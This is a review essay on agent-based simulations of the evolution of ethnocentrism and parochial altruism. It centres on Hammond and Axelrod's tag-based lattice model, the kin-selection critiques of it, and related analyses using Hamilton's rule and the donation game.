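# The Evolution of Ethnocentrism and Parochial Altruism in Agent-Based Models

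## The question and the concepts it needs

Evolutionary modellers use "ethnocentrism" to mean a tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Parochial altruism combines a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group with hostility towards other groups. For more than twenty years, political scientists, economists and biologists have asked how either could evolve, and many of them have used computer simulations of small populations under selection. The agents in these simulations inherit a few traits. When they meet, they help each other or refuse, and those that do well leave more offspring.

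The puzzle is why selection would favour such behaviour. An agent that helps a stranger loses something while the stranger gains, and if the two never meet again, the stranger cannot return the help. Helping only those who share an arbitrary marker, such as a colour, does not obviously solve the problem. Colour does not determine whether an agent helps, so a blue agent that helps nobody can still receive help from every blue agent that helps its own colour. The refusal to help other colours also needs explaining. It is not clear why helping only one's own colour should ever do better than both helping nobody, which avoids the loss, and helping everybody, which requires no marker.

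### Favouring, withholding and harming

"Us against them" can refer to three behaviours that are separate in the models. An agent can favour its in-group, the agents that share its marker. It can withhold help from its out-group, which is everyone else. Or it can harm the out-group even though doing so also harms itself, which biologists call spite. Some models include only helping and refusing to help, so their results don't bear directly on aggression.

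The sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in 1906 that loyalty inside a group and hatred of outsiders grow together out of conflict over scarce resources. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed, arguing in 1954 that attachment to the in-group comes first and that attitudes to outsiders can then range from mild liking to hatred. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, sided with Allport. In a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but how highly a group rated itself had essentially no correlation with its social distance from outsiders. Laboratory experiments also support Allport's view. People sorted into groups on a trivial basis favour their own group when dividing benefits, but the bias nearly disappears when they divide costs or unpleasant outcomes.

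Brewer acknowledged that attachment to one's own group and hostility toward other groups are linked when groups compete or feel threatened. She cited a South African study in which Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group also thought worse of Afrikaners, but not of English-speaking Whites.

A small formula makes the distinctions exact. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, write a person's preferences as

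u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ the payoff of an in-group member and xₒ that of an out-group member. The weights α and γ say how much the other people's payoffs count. Favouring the in-group means only that γ is smaller than α. Someone with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 favours the in-group and would still give up a little for an outsider. At γ = 0 the outsider's welfare counts for nothing, which Böhm and colleagues call neglect. Hate begins below zero: with γ = −0.2, a person would pay 1 to make an outsider lose anything more than 5.

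Researchers differ on what counts as "hate", so the word needs care. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel 2015) reports experiments in which 144 students could keep a token or spend it on their own group. There were two ways to spend it, at the same price. One helped only the player's own group. The other also took money from the other group in one game, and gave that group money in the other game. Weisel counted players as showing "outgroup hate" if they chose to do damage or if they declined to pass on the free benefit. The label is defensible there because helping the outsiders would have cost nothing extra. It would be wrong for a game in which every act of help has a price, since an agent that refuses outsiders may simply be saving its money.

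In the same experiment, players who spent more on harming outsiders in one game also spent more on withholding from them in the other, with a correlation of 0.48 or 0.72 depending on which game came first. The same people may therefore be prone to both, although withholding and harming are separate acts and a model has to treat them separately.

### The donation game

Most of the models use one very simple encounter. Two agents meet once. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to help. Helping costs the helper c and gives the other agent b, with b greater than c. This is the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to the agent choosing a row are:

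| | The other agent helps | The other agent does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 2 | −1 |
| Agent does not help | 3 | 0 |

An agent paired with a helper earns 3 by refusing to help and 2 by helping. If its partner refuses, it earns 0 by refusing and loses 1 by helping. Refusing is therefore better by 1, the cost of helping, whatever the partner does. Two agents that both refuse for this reason earn 0 each, although they would earn 2 each if both helped.

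Modellers have each pair of agents meet only once to rule out reciprocity as an explanation for cooperation. If the same two agents met repeatedly, each could repay help or punish its absence. Each point an agent gains slightly raises its chance of leaving offspring, so egoists can prosper without cunning if they leave more descendants than other agents.

### Tags and the four strategies

The marker is called a tag. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, define it as a characteristic that is heritable, observable and initially arbitrary, and they use four colours as tags. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, distinguish tags from signals because an agent cannot change its tag depending on whom it meets. The program does not tie any colour to a particular behaviour,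 and an agent can see another agent's colour but not its strategy.

Besides the tag, each agent inherits two rules, one for partners of its own colour and one for partners of any other colour. Each rule is either to help or to refuse, which gives four possible strategies.

| Strategy | Own tag | Different tag | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agent | helps | refuses | contingent altruist, discriminator |
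| Universal cooperator | helps | helps | humanitarian, pure altruist |
| Egoist | refuses | refuses | selfish agent |
| Traitor | refuses | helps | |

The traitor strategy looks perverse, but including it helps avoid building favouritism into the model. Some earlier tag models assumed that agents favour their own kind, so they could not explain where the favouritism came from. With all four combinations available, chance alone would make a quarter of the population ethnocentric, so any lasting excess needs a cause. The ethnocentric agent is milder than its name suggests, because it withholds help from outsiders but has no way to harm them in the donation game.

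### How a simulated population evolves

An agent-based simulation tracks every individual separately. In each period, the program pairs agents or lets neighbours interact, applies their rules, adds up each agent's gains and losses, and gives agents with higher totals a greater chance to reproduce. Some agents die, which makes room for offspring. Offspring inherit their parent's tag and both its rules, but occasionally a trait mutates. A blue ethnocentric agent may therefore have a red child with the same rules, and the two will refuse to help each other. Mutation may also produce a blue egoist in a cluster of blue helpers, where it benefits from their help without giving any. The program repeats this cycle for hundreds or thousands of periods, and researchers run the simulation many times because chance events early in a single run can affect its outcome.

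Agents in such a model follow rules fixed at birth and do not learn or deliberate. The population changes only because some rules leave more copies than others.

Hammond and Axelrod argue that a simulation is needed, even though each agent does very little, because tags, strategies and neighbourhoods all change together. An agent's success at a given moment therefore depends on events long past and some distance away. The usual algebra replaces this history with averages, which they argue lose what matters. However, a simulation only yields results for the settings somebody tried, and explaining those results takes separate work.

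### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

Suppose, ignoring tags, that a share p of the population are universal cooperators and the rest are egoists. If everyone meets at random, both types receive help from the same fraction of their partners, worth pb on average. Only the cooperators bear the cost of helping, so they do worse than the egoists by c in every meeting, whatever p is, and their share shrinks. In *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, Boyd and Schonmann (2019) explain that under random interaction the benefits of altruism do not change the relative fitness of the genes in the population, while the costs always fall on carriers of the altruistic ones.

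Helping can spread only with assortment, that is, when agents of one kind meet their own kind more often than chance would give. Iyer and Killingback (2020), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions*, represent it with a single number r. With probability r an agent meets its own type, and with probability 1 − r it meets a random member of the population. The expected payoffs per meeting are then

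- cooperator: rb + (1 − r)pb − c
- egoist: (1 − r)pb

Subtracting one from the other removes p, and cooperators do better exactly when

rb > c.

If b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.5 and cooperators make up a fifth of the population, a cooperator meets another cooperator in 60% of its encounters and earns an average of 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. An egoist meets a cooperator in 10% of its encounters and earns 0.3, so cooperators become more common even though they are rare at first. If r is 0.2 instead, cooperators earn 0.08 and egoists earn 0.48, so cooperators become less common. Cooperators spread only when r is greater than c/b, which is one third here.

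The inequality is called Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who reached it by thinking about families. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) took r to be the relatedness between helper and recipient. A gene for helping full siblings, where r is one half, spreads only if the gain is more than twice the loss. For half-siblings, where r is one quarter, the gain must be more than four times the loss. At b = 3 and c = 1, help would evolve for full siblings but not for half-siblings. Hamilton added that animals would come to help neighbours regardless of kinship only where the cost is very slight and the average neighbour is not too distant a relative.

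Family ties are one way of producing assortment, and there may be others. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that the basic requirement is for carriers of the helping trait to receive more help than non-carriers, whoever provides it. The example above fits this requirement, since 60% minus 10% is 0.5, which is r. They also argue that several supposedly rival theories of altruism describe different ways of meeting this same requirement, and that the real problem is to find the mechanism that directs help to helpers. This seems right, and it means that showing rb > c in some population explains little until we know why r is high there.

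What the rule can predict also depends on how researchers obtain b and c. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* points out that under one common definition, in which researchers estimate b and c by fitting a linear equation to the outcome, the rule holds whichever linear equation they choose. Used that way, the rule does little more than redescribe the outcome. In the calculation above, b and c are set beforehand, so the rule makes a prediction that could fail.

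In most of the models, the mechanism behind r is viscosity, the tendency of offspring to stay near their parents. If agents also interact only with neighbours, a helper's neighbours are often relatives that carry the same rules, so help reaches other helpers without any agent having to recognise another. But the relatives an agent helps also compete with it for nearby space. The biologist Peter Taylor found that in one standard model these two effects cancel exactly. *Kin selection of time travel* summarises the result: the level of altruism that selection favours does not depend on how readily offspring disperse. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists changes to Taylor's assumptions that stop the effects from cancelling, such as letting groups grow into empty sites. Whether a model leaves empty sites next to helpers is therefore a substantive assumption,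 though it looks like a programming detail.

Tags come back in at this point, because an agent that can read them can treat some neighbours differently from others. Axelrod and colleagues calculate r separately for neighbours with the same tag and for neighbours with different tags, and they measure it as similarity in the inherited rules themselves, without reference to ancestry. Setting aside any pull that selection on one rule exerts on the other, it favours discrimination when

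r(same tag) × b > c > r(different tag) × b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping only same-tag neighbours if similarity is above one third among them and below one third among other neighbours. If it is above one third in both groups, selection favours helping everyone, and if it is above one third in neither, helping no one. Traitors, who help only agents with a different tag, would need the reverse of the first pattern. The tag matters only if the population's history has left agents with the same tag more alike in their rules than agents with different tags.

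### Four positions

The literature divides into four positions. Hammond and Axelrod, whose lattice models started much of the debate, hold that markers sustain cooperation in conditions where it would otherwise fail. Critics reply that the markers in these models indicate common descent, so the result is kin selection and doesn't explain ethnic groups. A third position, best known from a model by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, is that altruism within groups and war between them evolved together, an idea that Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace to Darwin. The fourth is that wider cooperation wins under other conditions. Consistent with this view, Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, disputes the link between ethnocentrism and cooperation. Some of these positions are compatible, since the dispute over kin selection is about what r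 stands for in one family of models, while the argument about war concerns populations whose agents can harm outsiders as well as refuse to help them.

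## The case that group markers sustain cooperation

The best-known argument that markers sustain cooperation comes from one simulation, which two political scientists at the University of Michigan described in three papers. Axelrod and Hammond (2003) presented a working version, *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior*, at a conference in Chicago. Hammond and Axelrod (2006) published the finished model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*. That same year, they analyzed the model for theoretical biologists in a companion paper on expensive cooperation.

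Hammond and Axelrod argue that helping only agents of one's own colour can become the most common behaviour even though nothing in the program favours it. They add that when helping greatly reduces the helper's chance of reproducing, a population may need this discrimination in order to cooperate at all. The working version of their paper lists nine other mechanisms that can sustain cooperation among egoists, including states, markets, reciprocity and reputation, and proposes in-group favouritism as a further one. It lists kinship separately, though it also describes a shared tag as a weak and possibly deceptive sign of relatedness. Critics such as Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, think that kinship alone explains the result.

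### The model as an algorithm

The agents live on a square lattice of 50 by 50 sites. Opposite edges join, so every site has four neighbours (above, below, left and right). A site holds at most one agent, and agents never move. Each agent inherits one of four colours and the two rules for helping. The lattice starts empty, and every period has four stages.

1. Immigration: one new agent, with a random colour and random rules, appears on a random empty site.
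2. Interaction: every agent's potential to reproduce, which is its chance of producing one offspring in this period, returns to 12%. Each pair of adjacent agents then plays one donation game. Giving help lowers an agent's potential by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3.
3. Reproduction: the program goes through the agents in a new random order and gives each a chance to reproduce equal to its potential. The offspring takes an empty site next to its parent, and if there is none, the parent does not reproduce. Each of the three traits has a separate 0.5% chance of mutating.
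4. Death: each agent dies with a probability of 10%, which frees its site.

In *Ethnocentrism*, Wilensky's version of the program in the modelling language NetLogo, a mutated colour changes to one of the other three, and a mutated rule switches between helping and refusing.

An agent that exchanges help with all four neighbours has a 20% potential to reproduce. This would rise to 24% if it received their help without giving any, and fall to 8% if it helped all four and received nothing. With no help given or received, the potential is 12%, slightly above the agent's chance of dying, so even egoists multiply while there is room. Once the lattice fills up, agents compete for empty sites, and an agent with no empty site beside it cannot reproduce, however high its potential.

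Programming details that look trivial can change the model's results. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, tried to reproduce the model independently and at first failed. They proved that it makes no difference whether neighbours play simultaneously or in turn, as long as each agent deals with each neighbour once. But the results were affected by two other choices: their program let agents reproduce before they interacted, and it went through the agents in the same order every period, so those early in the list could fill empty sites first. In their first version, 68% of agents were ethnocentric and 80% of choices were cooperative, compared with 76% and 74% in the original. After they aligned the two programs, the figures were 75% and 77%, though the difference in cooperation was still statistically detectable. The independent replication therefore also produced an ethnocentric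 majority, but a difference of a few points between two versions of the model may come from the programming alone.

### What evolves

Each run lasts 2,000 periods, and the results are averages over the last 100 periods of ten runs. In those periods, 76% of agents are ethnocentric, three times the share expected by chance. Universal cooperators make up 13%, egoists 9% and traitors 2%.

Agents choose to help 74% of the time, even though most of them refuse to help three of the four colours. The rate is this high because offspring settle next to their parents, so 79% of interactions are between agents of the same colour. Agents help in 90% of those interactions and in 16% of interactions between colours, which gives an overall rate of about 74% (0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.16).

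Axelrod and Hammond then halved and doubled the parameters one at a time.

| Change from the standard case | Ethnocentric agents (%) | Cooperative choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Cost of helping 0.5 points | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| Cost of helping 2 points | 61.8 | 56.1 |
| Two colours | 69.4 | 78.1 |
| Eight colours | 79.1 | 71.7 |
| Mutation 0.25% per trait | 82.8 | 79.8 |
| Mutation 1% per trait | 67.1 | 69.0 |
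| One immigrant every two periods | 77.5 | 75.5 |
| Two immigrants per period | 74.4 | 71.4 |
| Lattice of 25 by 25 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| Lattice of 100 by 100 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| Runs of 500 periods | 73.9 | 73.4 |

They summarise the table as showing that at least two-thirds of agents are ethnocentric in every case. This slightly overstates the result, since the share is 61.8% when the cost is doubled, but ethnocentric agents are a clear majority in every row.

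The working version does not give a reason for each figure, but the rules suggest most of the reasons. Two neighbours that help each other normally gain 2 points each, but only 1 when the cost of helping is doubled, which halves their advantage over egoists that get no help.

Mutation probably matters more than immigration because it brings in more newcomers with the wrong traits. If the lattice holds 1,500 agents, about 150 die and about 150 are born each period. About two of the newborns have at least one mutated trait, while only one immigrant arrives. A mutant egoist is also usually born among relatives of its own colour that will help it, whereas an immigrant's colour is random. The small lattice may do worse partly because one immigrant per period is four times as many per site on a lattice of 625 sites as on one of 2,500, and partly because chance has a larger effect in a small population.

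When the number of colours changes, the share of ethnocentric agents and the amount of cooperation move in opposite directions. With only two colours, a neighbouring region is more likely to share an agent's colour, so ethnocentric agents refuse help to fewer of the agents they meet. Cooperation is higher than in the standard case, even though fewer agents are ethnocentric. The share of ethnocentric agents is therefore a poor guide to how much help a population gives.

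The result disappears under either of two changes to the model. In the first, offspring land on random empty sites. According to the paper, regions of one colour then never form, and nearby agents are no longer likely to be similar. Egoists take over, ethnocentric agents fall to 9% and cooperation falls to 5%. In the second, offspring stay near their parents but agents interact with partners from anywhere on the lattice, and cooperation is 22%.

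Another reported measure, ethnocentric behaviour, is the share of choices that either help an agent of the same colour or refuse to help one of a different colour. It is 88% in the standard case. When offspring land at random, hardly any agents are ethnocentric, but the measure is still 72% because it also counts egoists' refusals to help agents of another colour.

### Mistaken colours and a world of egoists

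The result holds up well when agents sometimes misread each other's colours. In runs where they did so in 10% of interactions, more than two-thirds of agents were still ethnocentric, and cooperation was 69%. Based on the figures above, cooperation would have fallen from 74% to about 70% if the errors had only misdirected help and changed nothing else. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes directly from the mistakes, and little from selection.

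Axelrod and Hammond contrast this with Tit for Tat, the strategy of repeating a partner's last move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even rare misperceptions hurt Tit for Tat unless it also includes some way of forgiving or making amends. Agents on the lattice have no memory, so a mistake doesn't affect the next meeting.

The standard run starts with an empty lattice, which might make it easier for helpers to establish themselves. Hammond and Axelrod therefore also started from a full lattice of egoists and allowed no immigration, so that helpers could appear only by mutation. By the end, 91% of agents were ethnocentric agents or universal cooperators, and 77% of choices were cooperative.

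The model's rules suggest one way the first helper could survive among egoists. An ethnocentric mutant whose neighbours all have other colours helps nobody, so it does exactly as well as the egoists around it. If it has a child, the child will usually share its colour and its rules, and the two then help each other. A universal cooperator in the same place would reduce its own chance of reproducing by helping all four neighbours from the start.

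### How regions keep free riders in check

An ethnocentric agent has no defence against an egoist of its own colour. Hammond and Axelrod follow whole regions of similar agents to explain why egoists nevertheless stay rare.

In the first periods, scattered immigrants start small colonies surrounded by empty space. Colonies whose members help their own colour grow faster, so both ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators do well at this stage. Later the colonies meet, and interactions at their borders determine which ones expand.

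When a region of red ethnocentric agents borders a region of blue egoists, neither group helps the other. But red agents at the border get help from the red agents behind them, while blue agents get no help. A red agent is therefore more likely to fill a site that becomes empty between them, and over many periods the red region expands.

Suppose a mutation produces a blue egoist inside a region of blue ethnocentric agents. At first it multiplies faster than any of its neighbours, and the blue ethnocentric agents cannot stop it. As its descendants spread, more of their neighbours are egoists, so they receive less help. Eventually they form a region of blue egoists, which ethnocentric agents of any other colour can displace. So although an egoist in a helpful region has more children than an ethnocentric agent there, ethnocentric agents have more grandchildren on average.

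Ethnocentric agents therefore keep free riders of other colours rare only by refusing to help them and by filling vacant sites faster. The authors report that ethnocentric regions also tend to expand against universal cooperators and traitors of a different colour.

This mechanism works only while several colours persist. If blue took over the whole lattice, no other colour would be left to displace blue egoists. Axelrod and colleagues say that egoism stays under control in a closely related model because no single tag ever takes over. The account of this mechanism comes from watching typical runs and could be persuasive but wrong, so it helps that the authors also ran the model without tags.

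### When helping costs twice as much

Axelrod and Hammond doubled the cost of helping to 2 points and left the benefit at 3. With four colours that agents could tell apart, 56% of choices were cooperative, compared with 14% when every agent appeared to have the same colour. This is the best evidence for their position, because the two sets of runs had the same costs, lattice and local reproduction, and differed only in whether agents could discriminate. An agent that cannot tell colours apart has to help everyone or no one. If it helps everyone, it also helps egoists in neighbouring groups, and the higher cost leaves it little margin for doing so.

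Hammond and Axelrod built further versions of their model with and without tags, and with and without spatial structure. Comparing the results shows where reading tags makes a difference.

| Cooperative choices (%) | No tags | Readable tags |
|---|---|---|
| Local interaction, standard cost | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Local interaction, doubled cost | 14.0 | 56.1 |
| Half of interactions random, standard cost | 44.4 | 57.5 |
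| No spatial structure, standard cost | 4.6 | 14.5 |

In the standard case, local reproduction and interaction are enough to sustain cooperation. Adding tags changes it by about one point, which is within the simulation's error. Bausch reports that removing groups from the model raises cooperation. But tags make a large difference when helping greatly reduces the helper's chance of reproducing, and a moderate one when half the interactions are with random partners.

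Without any spatial structure, tags do little to sustain cooperation, and fewer than a fifth of agents evolved a bias towards their own group. The paper's explanation is that a tag stops being useful as soon as an unrelated line of egoists evolves the same one. Axelrod had earlier built a model with Rick Riolo and Michael Cohen in which tags alone produced cooperation, but that model assumed the favouritism rather than letting it evolve.

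The biology paper also reports that, without tags, helpers make up at least half the population only when the cost of helping is at most 47% of the benefit. With tags, the limit rises to 78%. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of tags, because they count an ethnocentric agent as a full helper although it refuses to help agents of most colours. The share of cooperative choices is a fairer measure, and the gap there, between 14% and 56%, is also large.

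How much tags add also depends on details of the model other than cost. In the related model by Axelrod and colleagues, at the standard cost of one-third of the benefit, agents cooperate in 91% of interactions when they can read tags and in 16% when they can't. That difference is larger than the one in the original model at doubled cost. Unlike the original, this model keeps the population fixed at 2,000, has a fifth of the mutation rate, and places an offspring at the nearest free site when none is free beside its parent. In the original, that offspring would not be born. Axelrod and colleagues don't say which of these differences is responsible. Their result does show that the cost above which cooperation begins to need markers varies between models.

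The 2006 article claims that ethnocentrism "can be necessary to sustain cooperation" when cooperation is especially costly. The evidence supports this for this lattice at doubled cost, but it doesn't support a general claim that populations cooperate more when they divide into groups.

### What the authors claimed about people

From the start, the authors had in mind human ethnocentrism, which they call a nearly universal syndrome of attitudes and behaviours and connect with ethnic conflict, war, voting and consumer choice. They claim to have explained something much narrower. They modelled only in-group favouritism because, like Brewer, they took it to be largely separate from hostility to outsiders.

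They also deny making a genetic claim. Children might acquire the traits through genes, culture or, most plausibly in their view, both, and the program would be the same in each case. They say they preferred a simple model that gives insight to a complete and accurate description of society. They write that human ethnocentrism may well depend on more complex thinking, and that their model shows only that it need not. The simulation supports this, because agents that can only compare two colours end up favouring their own, but it does not show how people actually came to favour their own groups.

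In places, Axelrod and Hammond go further and suggest that the ability to tell groups apart can be regarded as the basis of social capital within a group, and that out-groups can promote harmony inside in-groups even when agents have very little cognitive ability. Sociologists since Sumner had linked internal harmony to competition with outsiders, usually assuming that people recognise a common rival. Agents on the lattice recognise no rival, and "harmony" among them means only that helpers remain common because regions of egoists lose ground to agents of other colours.

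The comparison with people also depends on what counts as a tag. The suggested tags are skin colour, language and religion, on the grounds that others can readily observe them, individuals find them hard to change, and parents pass them on more or less accurately. These conditions fit some groups better than others. People can convert, learn new languages and have parents from two groups, whereas an agent on the lattice has one parent and keeps the same colour for life.

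## The case that the lattice model shows kin selection

Offspring on the lattice settle beside their parents, so most of an agent's neighbours soon share its ancestry and its colour. Jansson argues that this is enough to explain the result. Colour indicates kinship, and agents that use it to decide whom to help avoid wasting help on non-relatives, which is a simple form of kin selection. On this view, human ethnocentrism is puzzling because people favour strangers who share only a marker with them, and a model whose agents mostly meet relatives cannot explain that.

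### Space without colours, and colours without space

Jansson rewrote the program in another language and averaged 100 runs for each setting, compared with ten in the original. When agents had no colours but still lived on the lattice, 80% were helpers. When colours were kept but the lattice was removed, so that partners met at random, egoists were the majority in every version.

| Random meetings | Egoists (%) | Traitors (%) | Ethnocentric agents (%) | Universal cooperators (%) |
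|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per period, four colours | 61.0 | 10.3 | 23.0 | 5.6 |
| One per period, two colours | 65.1 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| Four per period, four colours | 85.9 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| Four per period, two colours | 89.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The rows with four meetings are the fairer comparison because an agent on the lattice has up to four neighbours. More meetings also increase the effect of payoffs relative to luck.

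When agents meet at random and there are four colours, ethnocentric agents do better than the other two kinds of helper, but only because they help less. If the colours are equally common, an ethnocentric agent helps about a quarter of the agents it meets, a traitor about three quarters, and a universal cooperator all of them. With two colours, ethnocentric agents and traitors each help about half and do equally well. Discrimination therefore limits an agent's losses but does not make helping advantageous.

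Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One’s Children Close Fuels It*, separated local interaction from local reproduction in a different way. Agents always interacted with their four neighbours on the lattice, but in half of the simulations they placed offspring on random sites instead of next to the parent. They ran both versions with and without colours, at six ratios of benefit to cost between 1.5 and 4, and repeated each combination 30 times.

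With random placement, cooperation never emerged, whether or not agents could read colours. This helps to rule out the possibility that repeated contact between neighbours contributed to cooperation. Neighbours on the lattice meet every period until one of them dies, and random placement preserves that contact while removing only the family ties.

When offspring stayed close, cooperation rose to about the same peak with and without colour tags. The two versions diverged only after roughly 300 periods, when the lattice had filled up and groups of helpers had begun to meet egoists. Cooperation then declined without tags and held steady with them. The eventual gap was more than 40 percentage points when the benefit of helping was twice its cost, and less than 10 when it was four times its cost. Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that tags maintain cooperation but do not create it, which fits their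 results well.

### How closely colour tracks descent

To find out why reading colours helps, Jansson recorded the ancestry of neighbouring agents. Jansson counted two agents as relatives if they descended from the same immigrant, however distantly. Pairs of neighbours in the standard model divided as follows.

| | Same colour (%) | Different colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 71.2 | 3.5 |
| Non-relatives | 8.7 | 16.6 |

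About 75% of interactions are between relatives. Of the neighbours that share an agent's colour, 89% are its relatives, and of the neighbours that are its relatives, 95% share its colour. Parents and offspring make up 43% of all neighbours, and 99.5% of them share the agent's colour.

If an agent has 100 typical neighbours over its life and helps them all, about 25 of those it helps are non-relatives. If it helps only neighbours of its own colour, it withholds help from about 17 of those 25, but from only 3 or 4 of the 75 relatives. Discrimination on the lattice therefore rarely excludes family, though a marker this crude could easily have done so and made discrimination a poor policy.

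About one in six neighbours of a different colour is a relative, so Jansson slightly overstates the case in saying that ethnocentric agents exclude almost only non-relatives. But these relatives tend to be distant, and after more generations they are also more likely to carry different rules, so an agent loses less by refusing to help them.

### Making the cue worse, and making it better

If colour matters only as a sign of descent, ethnocentric agents should do worse when colour becomes a less accurate sign. Jansson raised the mutation rate for colour and kept the rate for the two helping rules at 0.5%. Universal cooperators overtook ethnocentric agents when about 30% of offspring changed colour, which is sixty times the standard rate, so the ethnocentric strategy tolerates many errors in colour as a sign of descent.

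At still higher mutation rates, the bias reversed. At 60%, most children differ in colour from their parents, and traitors outnumbered ethnocentric agents. At 75%, a child is equally likely to have any of the four colours, so its colour gives no information about its parent's. At 90%, traitors outnumbered universal cooperators as well. That rate is unrealistic, but this is probably the most persuasive of Jansson's tests, because selection favoured cooperation with whichever colours an agent's relatives tended to have, even when those were all the colours other than its own.

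In a related test, agents inherited colours normally but sometimes mistook a neighbour of their own colour for an outsider. They never mistook an outsider for a member of their own group. Universal cooperators took over once these errors made ethnocentric agents refuse to help about half of the neighbours who shared their colour.

Jansson then gave agents a better cue than colour. Some agents inherited rules based on colour, while others inherited rules based on whether a neighbour descended from the same immigrant ancestor. The record of ancestry could mutate at the same 0.5% rate as colour, and offspring with a mutated record founded a new family. Agents that helped only relatives reached 76% of the population, almost exactly the share that ethnocentric agents have in the original model. Ethnocentric agents fell to 16%, and no other strategy exceeded 3%.

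One objection is that these agents were simply given an excellent way to recognise relatives, while real organisms often have only cruder cues. The test doesn't refute the finding that a crude cue can work when it is the only one available, but it does show that the cue was a substitute for recognising relatives. Adding colours supports the same conclusion, because unrelated families then seldom share one. With 36 colours, the gap between the two kinds of discriminating agent fell below ten percentage points.

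Even without the lattice, when agents met at random, those that recognised descent made up 39% of the population, against 36% for egoists and 12% for ethnocentric agents. Jansson also reduced the death rate and the basic chance of reproducing to a tenth of their usual values, which gives each agent more interactions over a longer life. Agents that helped only relatives then rose to 64% and egoists fell to 23%. Helping by colour depends on the lattice because, with only four colours and no neighbourhoods, too many agents of the same colour are unrelated.

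### Small neighbourhoods and crowded lattices

The advantage also depends on how many neighbours an agent has. Ethnocentric agents did best with six, when they made up 77% of the population. With sixteen they only matched egoists, at 48%, so their lead ends at about fourteen. As the neighbourhood widens, parents, offspring and other close kin make up a smaller fraction of it.

Replacing the lattice with a ring that had a few links to distant agents raised the limit to about twenty neighbours. When all the links were random, the limit fell to four. People deal with far more than twenty others, and Jansson adds that in such small circles a person could learn who everyone is, so an arbitrary marker would be of little use.

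Bausch made the model's geographical assumptions adjustable and reached a similar conclusion. Small changes in where offspring settle significantly altered the probability of finding ethnocentric behaviour. Local interaction mattered only insofar as it made agents very likely to interact with close relatives.

Bausch also found that cooperation rises when groups are removed. This fits the case in which helping has a low cost relative to its benefit. The lattice alone then supports plenty of cooperation, and refusing to help other colours mostly reduces the amount of help given. The result can't hold at every cost, because Kaznatcheev and Shultz found the opposite, by a wide margin, when the benefit of help was only twice its cost.

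Axelrod and colleagues, who created the model, had earlier found evidence that geography matters. The 91% cooperation in their fixed-size version came from runs with 20% of sites vacant. Halving the vacant space pushed offspring further from their parents, and cooperation fell to 60%. Doubling it raised cooperation to 96%. With fully random placement, fewer than 1% of interactions were cooperative.

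### Do neighbours still face a dilemma?

Jansson also claims that agents on the lattice are not really playing a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating has a higher expected payoff even for the individual agent.

Whether this is right depends on the comparison. If 90% of a helper's neighbours help it and 40% of an egoist's do, then at the standard benefit and cost the helper gains an average of 1.7 per meeting and the egoist 1.2. In this comparison across the population, helpers do better because they live among other helpers, as Hamilton's rule requires.

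If one helper stops helping while its neighbours behave as before, it still receives help from 90% of them and no longer loses anything by helping, so its payoff rises from 1.7 to 2.7. The dilemma remains in this sense, which is why, in Hammond and Axelrod's account, egoists at first multiply fastest inside a helpful region. Jansson's claim is therefore correct about the average payoffs of the two types, but not about how an agent's payoff would change if it acted differently in the same place.

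Even the average advantage may not last. Axelrod and colleagues scattered the first agents in their simulations at random, so relatedness in the helping rule began at zero among neighbours of the same colour. It rose to 0.626 within 25 periods, which made the expected gain from the rule 0.626 × 3 − 1, or about 0.88 per act of help. By the end of the run relatedness had fallen to 0.328, almost exactly the ratio of cost to benefit, so the expected gain was about zero.

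Their explanation is that successful clusters grow. In a large cluster, two neighbours of the same colour may have parents that lived some distance apart. Agents in the interior also receive the most help and produce the most offspring, which then have to travel further to find a free site. Successful helping therefore gradually reduces the relatedness between neighbours that it depends on, which stops the rule from spreading to everyone.

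Among neighbours of different colours, relatedness was −0.047 at the end of the run, not clearly different from zero. Helping them carried the full fitness cost and brought the rule no offsetting gain. The difference between 0.328 and roughly zero allows discrimination to evolve. These figures come from the fixed-size version, and the balance may be somewhat different in the model that Jansson examined.

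### What the model's authors had already conceded

The accusation that "this is only kin selection" loses some of its force because the 2004 paper's title already calls the strategies kin-selection strategies. The paper presents the tag as a case of the "armpit effect", in which an animal recognises unfamiliar relatives by comparing them with itself, for example by scent. It also states that the simulation derives from one built to study ethnocentrism in humans. Much the same program thus appeared in a biology journal as a model of kin recognition and two years later in a political science journal as a model of ethnocentrism.

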